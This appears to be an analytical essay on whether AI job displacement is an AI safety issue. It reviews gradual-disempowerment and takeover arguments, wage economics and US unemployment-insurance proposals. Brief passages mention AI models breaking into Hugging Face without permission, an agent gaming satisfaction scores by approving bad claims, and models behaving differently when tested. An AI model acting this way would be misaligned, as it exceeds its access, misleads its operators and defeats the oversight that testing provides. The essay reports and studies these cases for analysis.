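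A broad field can avoid this by dividing its subject into clear categories, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does with malfunctions and effects on labour. Limiting safety to technical failure doesn't set priorities either, because technical failure still covers everything from a wrong refund to human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without distinguishing them. They propose using "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That is clearer, but it sets aside futures in which people survive under a permanent dystopia. Some critics fear such a future from machines that obey only a few owners.

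### When the technology works

Even if all this technical work succeeded, it wouldn't save the call-centre jobs, and it might end them sooner. Suppose a clerk costs the retailer $4 per refund, including the clerk's own mistakes. An AI agent costs 50 cents per refund, plus $100 for each mistake. If it gets 5% of refunds wrong, the average cost is $5.50, and the retailer keeps its clerks. If engineers make the agent safer by reducing its error rate to 1%, the average falls to $1.50, and the retailer has a strong reason to replace the clerks, so 400 people may lose their jobs.

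Lovely makes a broader version of this objection in his essay on the Hugging Face incident. He accepts that the incident shows how unpredictable AI models are, but thinks people should already have been organising to stop "the race to replace us". Making the models behave as intended would not stop that race, and would remove one of the reasons for slowing it down.

The debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI suggest how this could happen. Mills reports that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that staff are discussing whether to keep future models for internal use. A retailer can't buy a model that is kept internal, but it may still be able to buy products the company builds with it, so workers would be only partly protected. If researchers worked out how to control these models, the companies would have less reason to hold them back, and employers could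 use them to automate more jobs.

Some safety research, such as training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, has little effect on jobs. Research on detecting deception affects them more, because the better researchers get at showing that an AI agent is trustworthy, the fewer people an employer needs to supervise it. Employers save the most money when the agent can work without a person checking it.

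Defenders of technical work can reply that faulty AI is a poor way to protect jobs. Some employers will install it anyway, so workers will still lose their jobs and customers will suffer from its mistakes. Reliable AI also creates more wealth, which could pay for a safety net. These are good reasons to make AI reliable, but the 400 workers benefit only if somebody also sets up the safety net.

Berlinski herself argues for a life in which nobody has to work to pay the rent. Controllable AI might make that affordable, but governments would still have to decide who gets the money. Even a generous income might not replace the sense of purpose that Dan fears people will lose.

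## Could mass job loss itself lead to human loss of control?

Mass job loss could contribute to a loss of human control, but it would not be enough on its own. Several writers have described how people might lose influence once nobody needs their work, and in each account something else also has to go wrong. Economics supports part of the argument, since people who compete with AI at every task could earn almost nothing. Whether they would also lose control depends on who owns the machines and whether the machines obey the law.

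At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's warning that superhuman intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Twitter users mocked him because Altman had meant extinction. Jess Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, remembers the joke but now thinks job loss and extinction may be more closely related than they sound.

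### An economy that doesn't need people

Critch and Krueger made an early version of the argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They list "economic displacement of humans", in which AI has taken over so much of the economy that most people have no power to bid for humanity's survival, among the social conditions that could make extinction more likely.

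Critch and Krueger do not think ordinary automation would get that far. They consider a world in which machines do most of the trading and consuming, and call it bleak for many people but "not yet a global threat to human survival". It would become one if the trend continued like this:

1. People set up companies that run themselves, perhaps to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or more transparent.
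2. These companies outcompete and replace the institutions that people run.
3. Similar companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, so machines also supply the raw materials.
4. Together, the companies can maintain and expand an economy without any human help. People no longer have anything the companies need, so they lose their leverage in trade.
5. The machine economy uses up resources and produces waste. People can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so this endangers them unless the companies protect them for some reason other than the value of their work.

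Critch and Krueger call AI "prepotent" if it would change the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. A machine economy could be prepotent as a whole even if no single company in it were. Nobody in particular would have decided to build such an economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

The retailer that replaces 400 service staff is still far from this. It has human managers, shareholders and customers, and any of them can change what it does. Even a retailer with no employees would be under human control if its owners could give it orders or shut it down. In this account, the dangerous change is therefore the move to companies that no person directs. Job loss makes that change more serious because people who are no longer needed can't threaten to withhold their work.

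Critch and Krueger also describe a slower danger they call enfeeblement. If machines do most of the work, people may become physically and mentally weaker and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit. They suggest tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and literacy to detect a widespread decline. They admit that most research on how technology affects these abilities is observational rather than experimental, which makes it hard to base policy on.

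### Why the economy serves people now

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without a sudden takeover, or even a sudden jump in what AI can do. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, politics and culture as AI takes over the roles that gave people that influence.

Their economic argument begins with the example of a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, logistics workers and baristas earn money by providing it, and because she earns money doing work that somebody values. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. The economy mostly makes what people want because people do most of the work and most of the buying.

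People sometimes use this influence deliberately, for example when they strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think everyday, unintended influence matters more. Millions of shoppers, for example, together steer the economy just by buying coffee.

They expect several pressures to weaken this influence. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide. A company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for their staff, but few similar rules apply to AI. A call centre that expects to automate its managers' jobs in five years also has little reason to train new managers now, and may then have to automate because it has no one to promote.

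As people earn less, they also have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results:

- **Relative disempowerment:** people live well on dividends or government payments, but AI makes more and more of the economic decisions. GDP grows quickly, so the change may be hard to notice.
- **Absolute disempowerment:** AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford basic necessities in what looks like a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they can't understand or influence.

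The figures for spending and pay show how much the economy depends on people today, but not how much influence people would lose. If the retailer stops paying 400 clerks and its profits rise, the money goes to shareholders, who are also people. Human spending could stay at 70% of GDP even if nobody earned a wage, though a much smaller group might do most of it. For the economy to stop serving people altogether, the money would have to stop reaching them, or they would have to stop deciding how to use it.

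Kulveit and colleagues suggest that humans could lose control if AI systems in effect owned themselves, or worked so fast and on such a scale that their human owners couldn't supervise them. They acknowledge that economists usually worry instead about a small group of people holding most of the power. A call-centre worker might feel equally powerless in either case, but in the second, some humans would still be in control.

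Governments could try to prevent both outcomes, but they may have less reason to if they no longer need their citizens' work. States have depended on ordinary people for taxes, soldiers and labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights, and that it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less need to keep its citizens educated, loyal or represented.

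People as a whole could lose their influence this way even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. If they are right, job loss could lead to the loss of control that technical researchers most want to avoid, which is a better reason to include displacement in AI safety than the hardship of unemployment. But this connection depends on a long chain of predictions about politics and markets, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely it is.

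### Collapse without a takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives job loss a smaller part. It distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent machine turning the world's resources into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

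Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not appeared on a large scale because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. The richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. AI has also spread false information widely, made cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and helped governments watch their citizens.

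Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and nobody trusts the information they receive, so governments can't work together. Regional conflicts grow into wars. Economic damage has made the world more fragile, but the collapse begins with a cyberattack, which is a case of misuse.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered.

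Her scenario also ends in a collapse that leaves unemployed workers in danger during a blackout, but no AI system gains power over them. It therefore supports the idea that job loss could contribute to an existential catastrophe better than the idea that job loss leads to loss of control.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide towards disaster, with each harm feeding the next, without serious opposition. He thinks this overstates technology's power over events. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

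Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Workers who expect AI to make them powerless might organise against it while they still have power. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology does.

This is a serious gap in the scenarios, but Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that resistance might fail because the companies that profit from replacing people could use the profits to influence politics and public opinion. Resistance also gets harder with time. A strike by the retailer's 400 staff would stop refunds today, but it would achieve nothing once the agent did all their work. Jedlička has good reason to say the outcome is not inevitable, but the people he is counting on have the most leverage early, when the danger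 is hardest to see. A backlash might not make things safer either, since he expects it could bring major social conflict.

### Two results of the same cause

Grace argues that unemployment and extinction are often the same problem. She thinks both would result from the same three developments: people build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. Her reasoning doesn't depend on one leading to the other.

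People get what they want by earning money, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. More capable agents with different goals could beat them at all of these. Job loss would be only the most visible defeat. Grace finds it implausible that people could be useless to employers and still do well at political strategy. She likens asking whether someone worries more about job loss or loss of control to asking whether a driver wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

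Grace accepts that if people lost only their jobs, the result would be an "excruciating upheaval" but probably not extinction. She also describes how mass job loss and extinction could each happen without the other. AI that cared about people in the right way could do all the work and leave them alive and well. An extremely capable AI could decide to kill everyone before many people had lost their jobs.

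These exceptions weaken the case for treating the two as one problem. In her account, whether unemployed people survive depends on the AI's goals, which is a question of alignment. A safety net would help people pay the rent, but it wouldn't change the goals of an AI that was taking over. Someone who accepted her whole argument would have a good reason to put technical research first.

Her argument also applies only to AI that is better than people at everything. Today, an AI agent that handles refunds can replace call-centre staff while being unable to run a political campaign. Cold Takes questions whether AI would replace low-skilled workers decades before high-skilled ones, since that idea may wrongly assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for AI as for people. If the gap is short, skilled workers would have little time to use their remaining influence on everyone else's behalf.

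Whittlestone bases her argument on the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. She says it assumes that AI will become better than people at most mental tasks, that businesses will automate most valuable work, and that people will fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. She calls these assumptions debatable but not unreasonable.

Much of the conclusion follows from the assumption about high-level control. If people can't direct the AI systems that run the economy, they have already lost a great deal of control, whatever happens to jobs. Mass unemployment need not leave machines in charge if people can still direct those systems. Job loss matters because it removes another source of influence that people could have used when control from the top failed.

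Whittlestone also sees a reason to protect some jobs before others if the aim is to keep humans in control, because some jobs in politics, infrastructure and the economy give people more power over what happens. Concern about the hardship of unemployment gives no obvious reason to rank jobs this way. She suggests considering whether certain kinds of job should be reserved for humans. These would probably not include the jobs of the 400 service staff, which may disappoint trade unions.

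The table compares the part that job loss plays in these arguments. Whittlestone's follows that of Kulveit and colleagues.

| Argument | What job loss does | What else has to happen | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Takes away people's leverage in trade | Companies run and expand an economy without people | The machine economy makes the world unliveable |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Takes away income and political influence | AI gains control of resources and decisions, and resistance fails | Permanent loss of human influence, perhaps extinction |
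| Kasirzadeh | Weakens society, along with several other harms | A shock, such as a cyberattack on power grids | Collapse without recovery |
| Grace | Shows that AI is outcompeting people | AI agents have goals that conflict with people's | Extinction, either suddenly or by many small losses |

### How low could wages fall?

Several of these arguments depend on the assumption that human work could lose most of its economic value. Comparative advantage would still leave people with something worth trading, but their work might pay very little, as a simple calculation shows.

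Suppose an AI agent can handle 100 refunds or translate 20 letters in an hour, while a clerk can handle 10 refunds or translate one letter. The agent is better at both tasks, but the clerk is a tenth as productive at refunds and only a twentieth as productive at translation, so she is most useful handling refunds. Each hour she spends on them saves the agent six minutes, enough to translate two more letters.

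Those six minutes are also the most that her hour is worth to an employer. If the agent costs $0.50 an hour, six minutes of its time cost 5 cents, and no employer who can hire the agent has a financial reason to pay her more. In general, her hourly wage can't exceed

c × h/a

where c is the hourly price of the AI, h is what the person produces in an hour, and a is what the AI produces in an hour. The ceiling depends on the task in which h/a is highest, since she can choose to do that one.

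If computing power is scarce, the clerk's pay can be much higher. Suppose demand pushes the agent's price to $500 an hour. The six minutes it needs to do an hour of her work then cost $50, so she could earn up to $50 an hour even though she is no better at her job. Comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and only the price of AI has changed.

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches a similar result with a formal model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. A worker's pay then can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

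Restrepo also explains why AI would not leave any essential work entirely to people. Suppose machines produced all the energy and people did all the deliveries. Energy production could keep growing with computing power, but the number of delivery workers would not, so deliveries would hold back the economy. AI would therefore eventually do deliveries too. People might still keep some less essential jobs to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but only while they were cheaper than the machines that could replace them.

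His model is more hopeful for workers as a group, because total wages end up no lower than before AI, although some workers can still lose badly. This is because a small share of workers could produce as much as they used to if they moved to a zone without AI and worked exactly as before. If an efficient, competitive economy doesn't send them there, they must already be producing at least as much outside the zone, and their pay reflects that.

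Whether this is consistent with a wage of 5 cents an hour depends on how much 5 cents can buy. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* asked whether wages or the prices of the things people want would fall faster. A clerk who works eight hours at 5 cents an hour earns 40 cents. She can feed herself if AI has cut the cost of a day's food to 10 cents, but not if the food costs $5.

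Land and energy could keep food expensive. Restrepo's hopeful result assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone without AI also needs land, it has to compete with data centres for that land. Restrepo thinks AI could limit the damage by helping to expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, expects that technology will eventually stop improving fast enough to make up for the shortage. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

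In the past, wages too low to live on would have risen again because workers would have starved, leaving employers with fewer people to hire. AI removes that limit because machines can keep working for less than any human could live on.

The ceiling applies only if AI can do the same job as a person. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people and AI are not perfect substitutes, and that the owners of AI will spend some of their gains on goods and services that humans can produce. For example, a diner who wants a human waiter won't accept a robot at any price. Restrepo doubts that this preference would always last. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if an AI system had the skills of the best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired.

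Even if wages hold up, workers could have a much smaller part in the economy. Restrepo puts the world's current computing power at about 10²¹ operations a second. If it grew a billionfold, to 10³⁰, and replacing one person's work took 10¹⁸, the top of the range he gives for a human brain, the work of all 8 billion people would earn less than 1% of total income. People might be no poorer than they are now, but the economy could manage without them because nearly all its income would come from elsewhere.

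Workers would not get much warning from their wages either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which pay rises while AI takes over some tasks, then collapses before AI has taken over all of them. People who can still do something AI can't are especially valuable until AI learns to do it too.

### Can people live on what they own?

People don't need wages if they have enough income from other sources. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) predicts that full automation will make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, partly because people also earn income from investments. Its publisher, the company Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automation, but the distinction between wages and living standards is sound.

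Some people who take extinction seriously don't think unemployment would cause it. They argue that a family that owns a farm can use a cheap robot to grow its food, even if nobody will pay the family to work. Humanity as a whole owns the land, the power stations and the machines, so people can live on what these produce, however low wages fall, as long as everyone respects property rights.

According to this objection, the real danger is that AI will stop respecting property. A superhuman AI might seek things that people refuse to sell, and taking them might be easier than paying. It might also use the Earth's resources without keeping the planet habitable for people, if that were easier. Calling this unemployment would be misleading, because the AI would be seizing resources instead of trading for them.

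One reply is that many people have little property to live on. By one estimate, the poorest 55% of the world's population own about 1% of its wealth. The contractors near Johannesburg who lost their call-centre work can't live off what they own. If their work became worthless, they would depend on charity or governments, and their own government might have no AI companies to tax.

Defenders of the objection answer that this would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because people with property would survive, and so humanity would too. That distinction is fair if existential risk means only extinction, but the term also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Leaving billions of people destitute would be one of the worst disasters in history, and some people think permanent dependence on a small group of owners would be only slightly better than extinction.

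Another reply is that property rights depend on who enforces them. A landowner keeps her land because judges, police and soldiers will defend her claim to it, and governments have had to recruit those people from the population. If AI does this work too, the security of her claim depends on whether that AI is aligned, so property rights can't be a separate line of defence.

If developers can make powerful AI obey property law, they can probably also make it obey laws against killing people and laws that provide help for the poor. Mass unemployment would then be a political problem of how to share wealth. If developers can't make AI obey property law, having a job or owning shares wouldn't protect anyone for long.

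People might also give up control of their property without theft. Owners could let AI manage their farms and businesses because it earned them more money, and each owner might be right to do so. Some systems might keep running a business after its owner died without heirs. The law is an obstacle to this, since software can't own property and governments usually claim estates that nobody inherits. But even a living owner may have little practical control if she no longer understands the decisions made in her name, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

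The property objection defeats the claim that unemployment alone would wipe out humanity. It is weaker against the claim that unemployment would leave most people less able to protect themselves, because the objection relies on a legal system that ordinary people would no longer be needed to run or defend.

### Income without power

Governments could give a basic income to people who own nothing. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* points out that this could change how people take part in society, because work is most people's main source of bargaining power. Workers won higher pay and a 40-hour week because the economy depended on them. People who live on a basic income instead of working have no labor to withhold if the government cuts it.

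Restrepo makes a similar point. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world where machines could do everything, he writes, "we would not be missed". He is writing mainly about meaning and purpose, but the point also applies to strikes, which work only if the strikers' labor is needed.

Work isn't the only source of power, though. Pensioners no longer work, but politicians still compete for their votes. Their position may be safer than that of people in a fully automated economy, because today's workers expect to draw pensions themselves and so have a reason to defend them.

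Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need much of its citizens' money. Kuwait and Qatar fund generous public services largely from oil and gas, don't tax their citizens' wages and give them limited political power. Norway also became rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people's influence even when the state has another source of income. But all three countries still need people to work as police officers, soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen if machines did those jobs too.

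Whittlestone argues that giving people enough money to live on is a very different task from making sure they have power in a society where they don't have jobs. She suggests looking for economic and political systems that tie power less closely to work, but says she doesn't yet know how to think about what those systems would be.

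## What policies follow from each framing, and do they conflict?

Most of the policies don't conflict. Protecting people from displacement mainly takes public money, while preventing technical failure mainly takes rules for the companies that build AI, and a government can do both. The two aims overlap most on slowing deployment, which gives engineers time to find faults and workers time to find other jobs. They conflict over a few measures, such as making powerful models open to everyone. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is too short to help workers much.

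### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

American politicians and researchers have proposed many ways to protect workers from AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- **Brakes** slow the automation of jobs to buy time, without discouraging employers from using AI in general.
- **Steers** push employers towards AI that helps their staff, and workers towards occupations that AI threatens less.
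- **Buffers** reduce the harm to people who lose work. Unemployment insurance is the main one.
- **Shifts** change the role of paid work itself, for example through a shorter working week or public ownership of part of the AI industry.

Several states have passed laws limiting the use of AI, often to protect the public as much as jobs. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of mental health professionals and community college teachers. A 2024 California law requires human judgement when algorithms help make sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment, and other states have passed similar laws. Brookings points out that relatively few people make decisions like these, so the laws protect few livelihoods.

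A broader brake could let companies automate but not lay people off. Suppose a call centre has 800 staff and 30% of them leave by choice each year. If the company stops replacing them, it will have 560 staff after one year and 392 after two. It will have halved its workforce without laying anyone off, but more than 400 posts that would have gone to new applicants will no longer exist. The harm will have moved from current staff to people looking for work, many of them young, a group that already seems to be losing out.

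Steers are meant to change what employers do with AI. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In the retailer's case, that could mean a system that shows clerks a customer's history and suggests an answer, instead of one that replies to the customer itself. Governments could encourage such tools through purchasing, taxes and research funding. Johnson's example, according to Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026), was the $1 million prize that the US defence research agency DARPA offered in 2004 for a self-driving car. The prize shows that a government can influence research for little money, although driverless taxis don't make taxi drivers' skills more valuable.

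A tool that helps workers can still reduce the number of jobs. If it lets each clerk handle 25% more customers and the number of customers stays the same, a retailer with 400 clerks needs only 320. Policies that steer AI toward helping workers therefore work best where there is more work than people to do it, as in nursing.

Shifts are the slowest to take effect. Anthropic wants every American to have a capital account, an investment fund started by the government that could hold shares in AI companies. If the government puts in $1,000 and the account grows by 7% a year, it will hold about $2,000 after ten years, which is roughly two weeks' pay for someone earning $50,000 a year. Anthropic accepts that these accounts won't cushion job losses in the near future, so anyone who loses work soon will depend on buffers.

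### What a laid-off clerk would receive

American employers pay for unemployment insurance through payroll taxes, and each state sets its own rules. To qualify, a worker generally must have recent earnings, have lost her job through no fault of her own and be looking for another. Benefits usually last up to 26 weeks.

Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 that would provide 52 weeks of benefits if unemployment reached 8.5%, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Other proposals would add wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take lower-paid jobs. An American scheme for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, capped at $10,000.

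Suppose one of the retailer's clerks earns $50,000 a year and lives in a state where unemployment benefits replace half of her pay. She loses her job to the refund agent, spends a year out of work and then finds a job at $40,000. She loses $50,000 in wages in the first year and $10,000 in each of the next two, or $70,000 in all. The table shows what she would receive before tax if wage insurance had the same terms as the trade scheme but no age limit.

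| Scheme | Payments over three years | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unemployment insurance, 26 weeks | $12,500 | 18% |
| Ordinary insurance plus wage insurance | $22,500 | 32% |
| Unemployment insurance for 52 weeks | $25,000 | 36% |
| 52 weeks plus wage insurance | $35,000 | 50% |

For 5 million workers like her, ordinary insurance would cost $62.5 billion over three years, and the most generous combination would cost $175 billion. The net cost of wage insurance could be lower. Anthropic cites American research suggesting that it pays for itself because people return to work sooner, claim less in benefits and pay more tax, though studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

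These figures apply only if the clerk receives benefits. Only about one in four unemployed Americans does, and in some states the figure is below 13%, according to Common Dreams' *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion piece. The rules exclude many part-time, temporary and contract workers. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that in 2026 claims did not rise when unemployment did, and that researchers attribute this to differences between state rules.

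A worker who loses her job may also lose her health insurance, because many Americans get it through their employer. She can keep her old plan if she pays her former employer's share as well as her own. A column carried by ArcaMax suggests enrolling people in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, when they apply for unemployment benefits. This might help her as much as several more weeks of benefits.

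Wyden's bill would provide 52 weeks of benefits only if unemployment reached 8.5%, and the national rate was 4% in November 2026. The US labour force is roughly 170 million people, so another 7.7 million would have to be out of work to reach that threshold. If AI displaced 5 million people and none of them found another job, the rate would rise to only about 7%. A displaced clerk might still get more than 26 weeks, because a federal programme set up in 1970 extends benefits when a state's unemployment is high. But these extensions can start late and unevenly, according to Anthropic.

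A graduate who never gets hired is worse off still. She has no earnings record, so she can't claim unemployment insurance, and she has no previous wage for wage insurance to top up. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed making large companies report AI-related layoffs, but she wouldn't appear in those reports because nobody laid her off. If AI harms young people mainly by reducing hiring, most of the proposals in Congress wouldn't cover them.

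### Insurance for a loss that might be permanent

Unemployment insurance is designed for people who will find other jobs. Nobody knows whether people displaced by AI will, so Marinescu proposes two programmes. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give them longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for a limited time. The second, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small cash benefit, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs came back, most of the support would come from the insurance. If jobs became permanently scarce, the government could raise the dividend until people could rely on it.

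The dividend would reach the graduate, but paying even $100 a month to 270 million American adults would cost $324 billion a year. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI use, and a 50% tax on excess profits. If digital advertising brings in $300 billion a year, the 5% tax would raise $15 billion, or less than $5 a month for each adult. To fund the $100 payment, the other two taxes would have to raise the remaining $309 billion.

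Adjustment insurance is cheaper because it covers fewer people, but someone has to decide who lost their job to AI. That is easy when the retailer brings in the refund agent and dismisses 400 clerks the next month, but much harder when an insurance company stops hiring while interest rates are high and some of its staff are using Claude. Companies can also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, because investors welcome that explanation.

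Because it is hard to predict which jobs AI will displace, The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead of creating special schemes. Ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the profession has since grown more popular. A subsidy for radiologists based on his prediction would have helped the wrong people. Ordinary insurance pays regardless of why someone lost their job, so a government doesn't have to guess which occupations AI will hit.

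Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* takes the other side and sets out the details and costs of a new scheme for disruption by AI. As its name suggests, transition insurance suits someone who has another job to move to. Whether a new scheme is better than repairing the existing system depends partly on whether people who lose their jobs to AI need something that other unemployed people don't. The clerk and a waiter whose restaurant has closed both need to pay the rent. But if the clerk's whole occupation is disappearing, she may need longer support and more help to change careers.

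The blog Overcoming Bias has suggested insuring against the extreme case with assets that pay out only if machines take most jobs. If the chance of this is 1% a year, a worker who earns $30,000 could insure one year's wages for about $300 a year. Insuring 20 years' wages would cost her $6,000 a year, a fifth of her pay. She would also need to trust the insurer to survive an economic upheaval that affected all its customers at once.

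Anthropic's framework of June 2026 ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends preparation, including capital accounts, wage insurance and tax credits for companies that retrain staff instead of dismissing them. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and give monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and to those who, like the graduate, have searched for a first job and not found one. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, benefits would gradually stop depending on people's old wages and move towards a common minimum. The framework also lists new taxes and a basic income as options for that stage, without endorsing them.

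Anthropic sells the technology that would cause the unemployment, so its proposals need to be read with that in mind. The tax credits would go to companies that adopt AI, which are its customers and potential customers, while it lists taxes on AI use among the ideas it is "not yet ready to advocate". But it says it is willing to pay more tax, and at around 10% unemployment it would support regulations to slow the pace of displacement. Anthropic also acknowledges in its framework that the measures may conflict, which many plans leave out. A tax credit for keeping people in jobs makes sense in a short crisis but could get in the way if society later needs to separate income from employment.

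Most of these schemes give people money without giving them more influence over what employers do. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting trade unions and other worker organisations run unemployment funds alongside the states. Workers could choose a union-run fund, which would then receive their payroll contributions. Employers, workers and the federal government would all pay in. The fund would provide benefits, retraining and help finding a job.

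Hertel-Fernandez hopes this would also bring people into contact with unions, whose share of the workforce has fallen from about a third in the mid-twentieth century to about a tenth. Brookings found that the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to a union. But membership alone wouldn't let the clerk bargain over the refund agent, and by the time she claims benefits, the retailer has already replaced her. The plan is more useful to people who join a fund while they still have jobs.

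### Have programmes like these failed before?

In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and former Republican senator Gramm object that earlier programmes did little for the people they were supposed to help and raised costs for everyone else. They argue that a society gains from new technology when workers and capital move quickly to better uses, and warn that a larger safety net could leave millions idle.

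History gives them some support. Equitable Growth (2026), whose researchers generally favour public programmes, accepts that past efforts to help people through economic upheavals largely failed, especially for those hurt by global trade. The main American programme for those workers, Trade Adjustment Assistance, required them to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Research on traditional government retraining is mixed. Unemployment insurance also performed badly during the pandemic, when many states took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

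Other evidence counts against them, much of it in the studies Anthropic cites. During the Great Recession and the pandemic, longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Short training courses run with particular employers significantly raised participants' incomes, while career counselling and help with job searches raised earnings slightly. Marinescu also concludes that generous support has generally had little effect on people's willingness to work, and that any such effect matters less if AI makes jobs scarce everywhere.

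Solon and Gramm therefore have a good case against retraining people without knowing who will hire them, but a weaker case against insurance, which is meant to replace income and has done so fairly well for the people who received it. Trade Adjustment Assistance casts doubt on special schemes, including those for AI, that require people to prove why they lost their jobs. It doesn't show that a simpler and more generous system would fail.

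The policy analyst Matt Bruenig has argued that AI does not require a new solution because existing welfare states already solve the problem. Denmark, for example, lets employers hire and fire fairly easily, pays generous benefits to people who lose their jobs, and works hard to help them find new ones. A Danish clerk who lost her job to AI could use the same system as one whose employer had gone bankrupt. In *AI and Jobs*, econjared suggests that Americans are more afraid of AI than people in other rich countries partly because they have a weaker safety net and less trust in government to provide one.

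This is a strong argument about temporary displacement, and it is practical because a government can copy a system that works elsewhere. But it doesn't help the contractors near Johannesburg unless South Africa can afford such a system. Only 52% of the world's population has any kind of social protection.

Permanent displacement would strain even a generous welfare state, which would have to support more people with less tax from wages. About two-thirds of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026), which cites estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of working hours over 10 to 15 years. If tax from labour fell in proportion, federal revenue would fall by about 7% to 10%, before counting any extra tax on profits. RAND's policy options include a value-added tax, higher taxes on investment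 gains and a lower payroll tax for employers, which would make people cheaper to employ. RAND recommends taxing outcomes, such as high profits per person, rather than a particular technology.

### What the technical framing asks for

Rules against technical failure apply mainly to developers, who also bear much of the cost. The most basic rule is that a developer tests its model for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour before release. A careful customer then runs its own trial. Suppose the retailer tries the refund agent on 1,000 old claims and it makes no mistakes. The retailer can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, but the agent could still make up to 150 mistakes a month if it handles 50,000 refunds. The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in use as in the trial, which may be wrong if it can tell when someone is testing it.

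Incident reporting is useful because some faults will appear only after release. If one shop reports that its agent approves bad claims to earn high satisfaction scores, other retailers can look for the same problem. Security rules are meant to stop criminals from stealing a model, and to stop the model from accessing computers without permission, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The strictest rules limit training or release. A company might have to stop developing a model until it has safeguards, or sell it only to a few approved customers.

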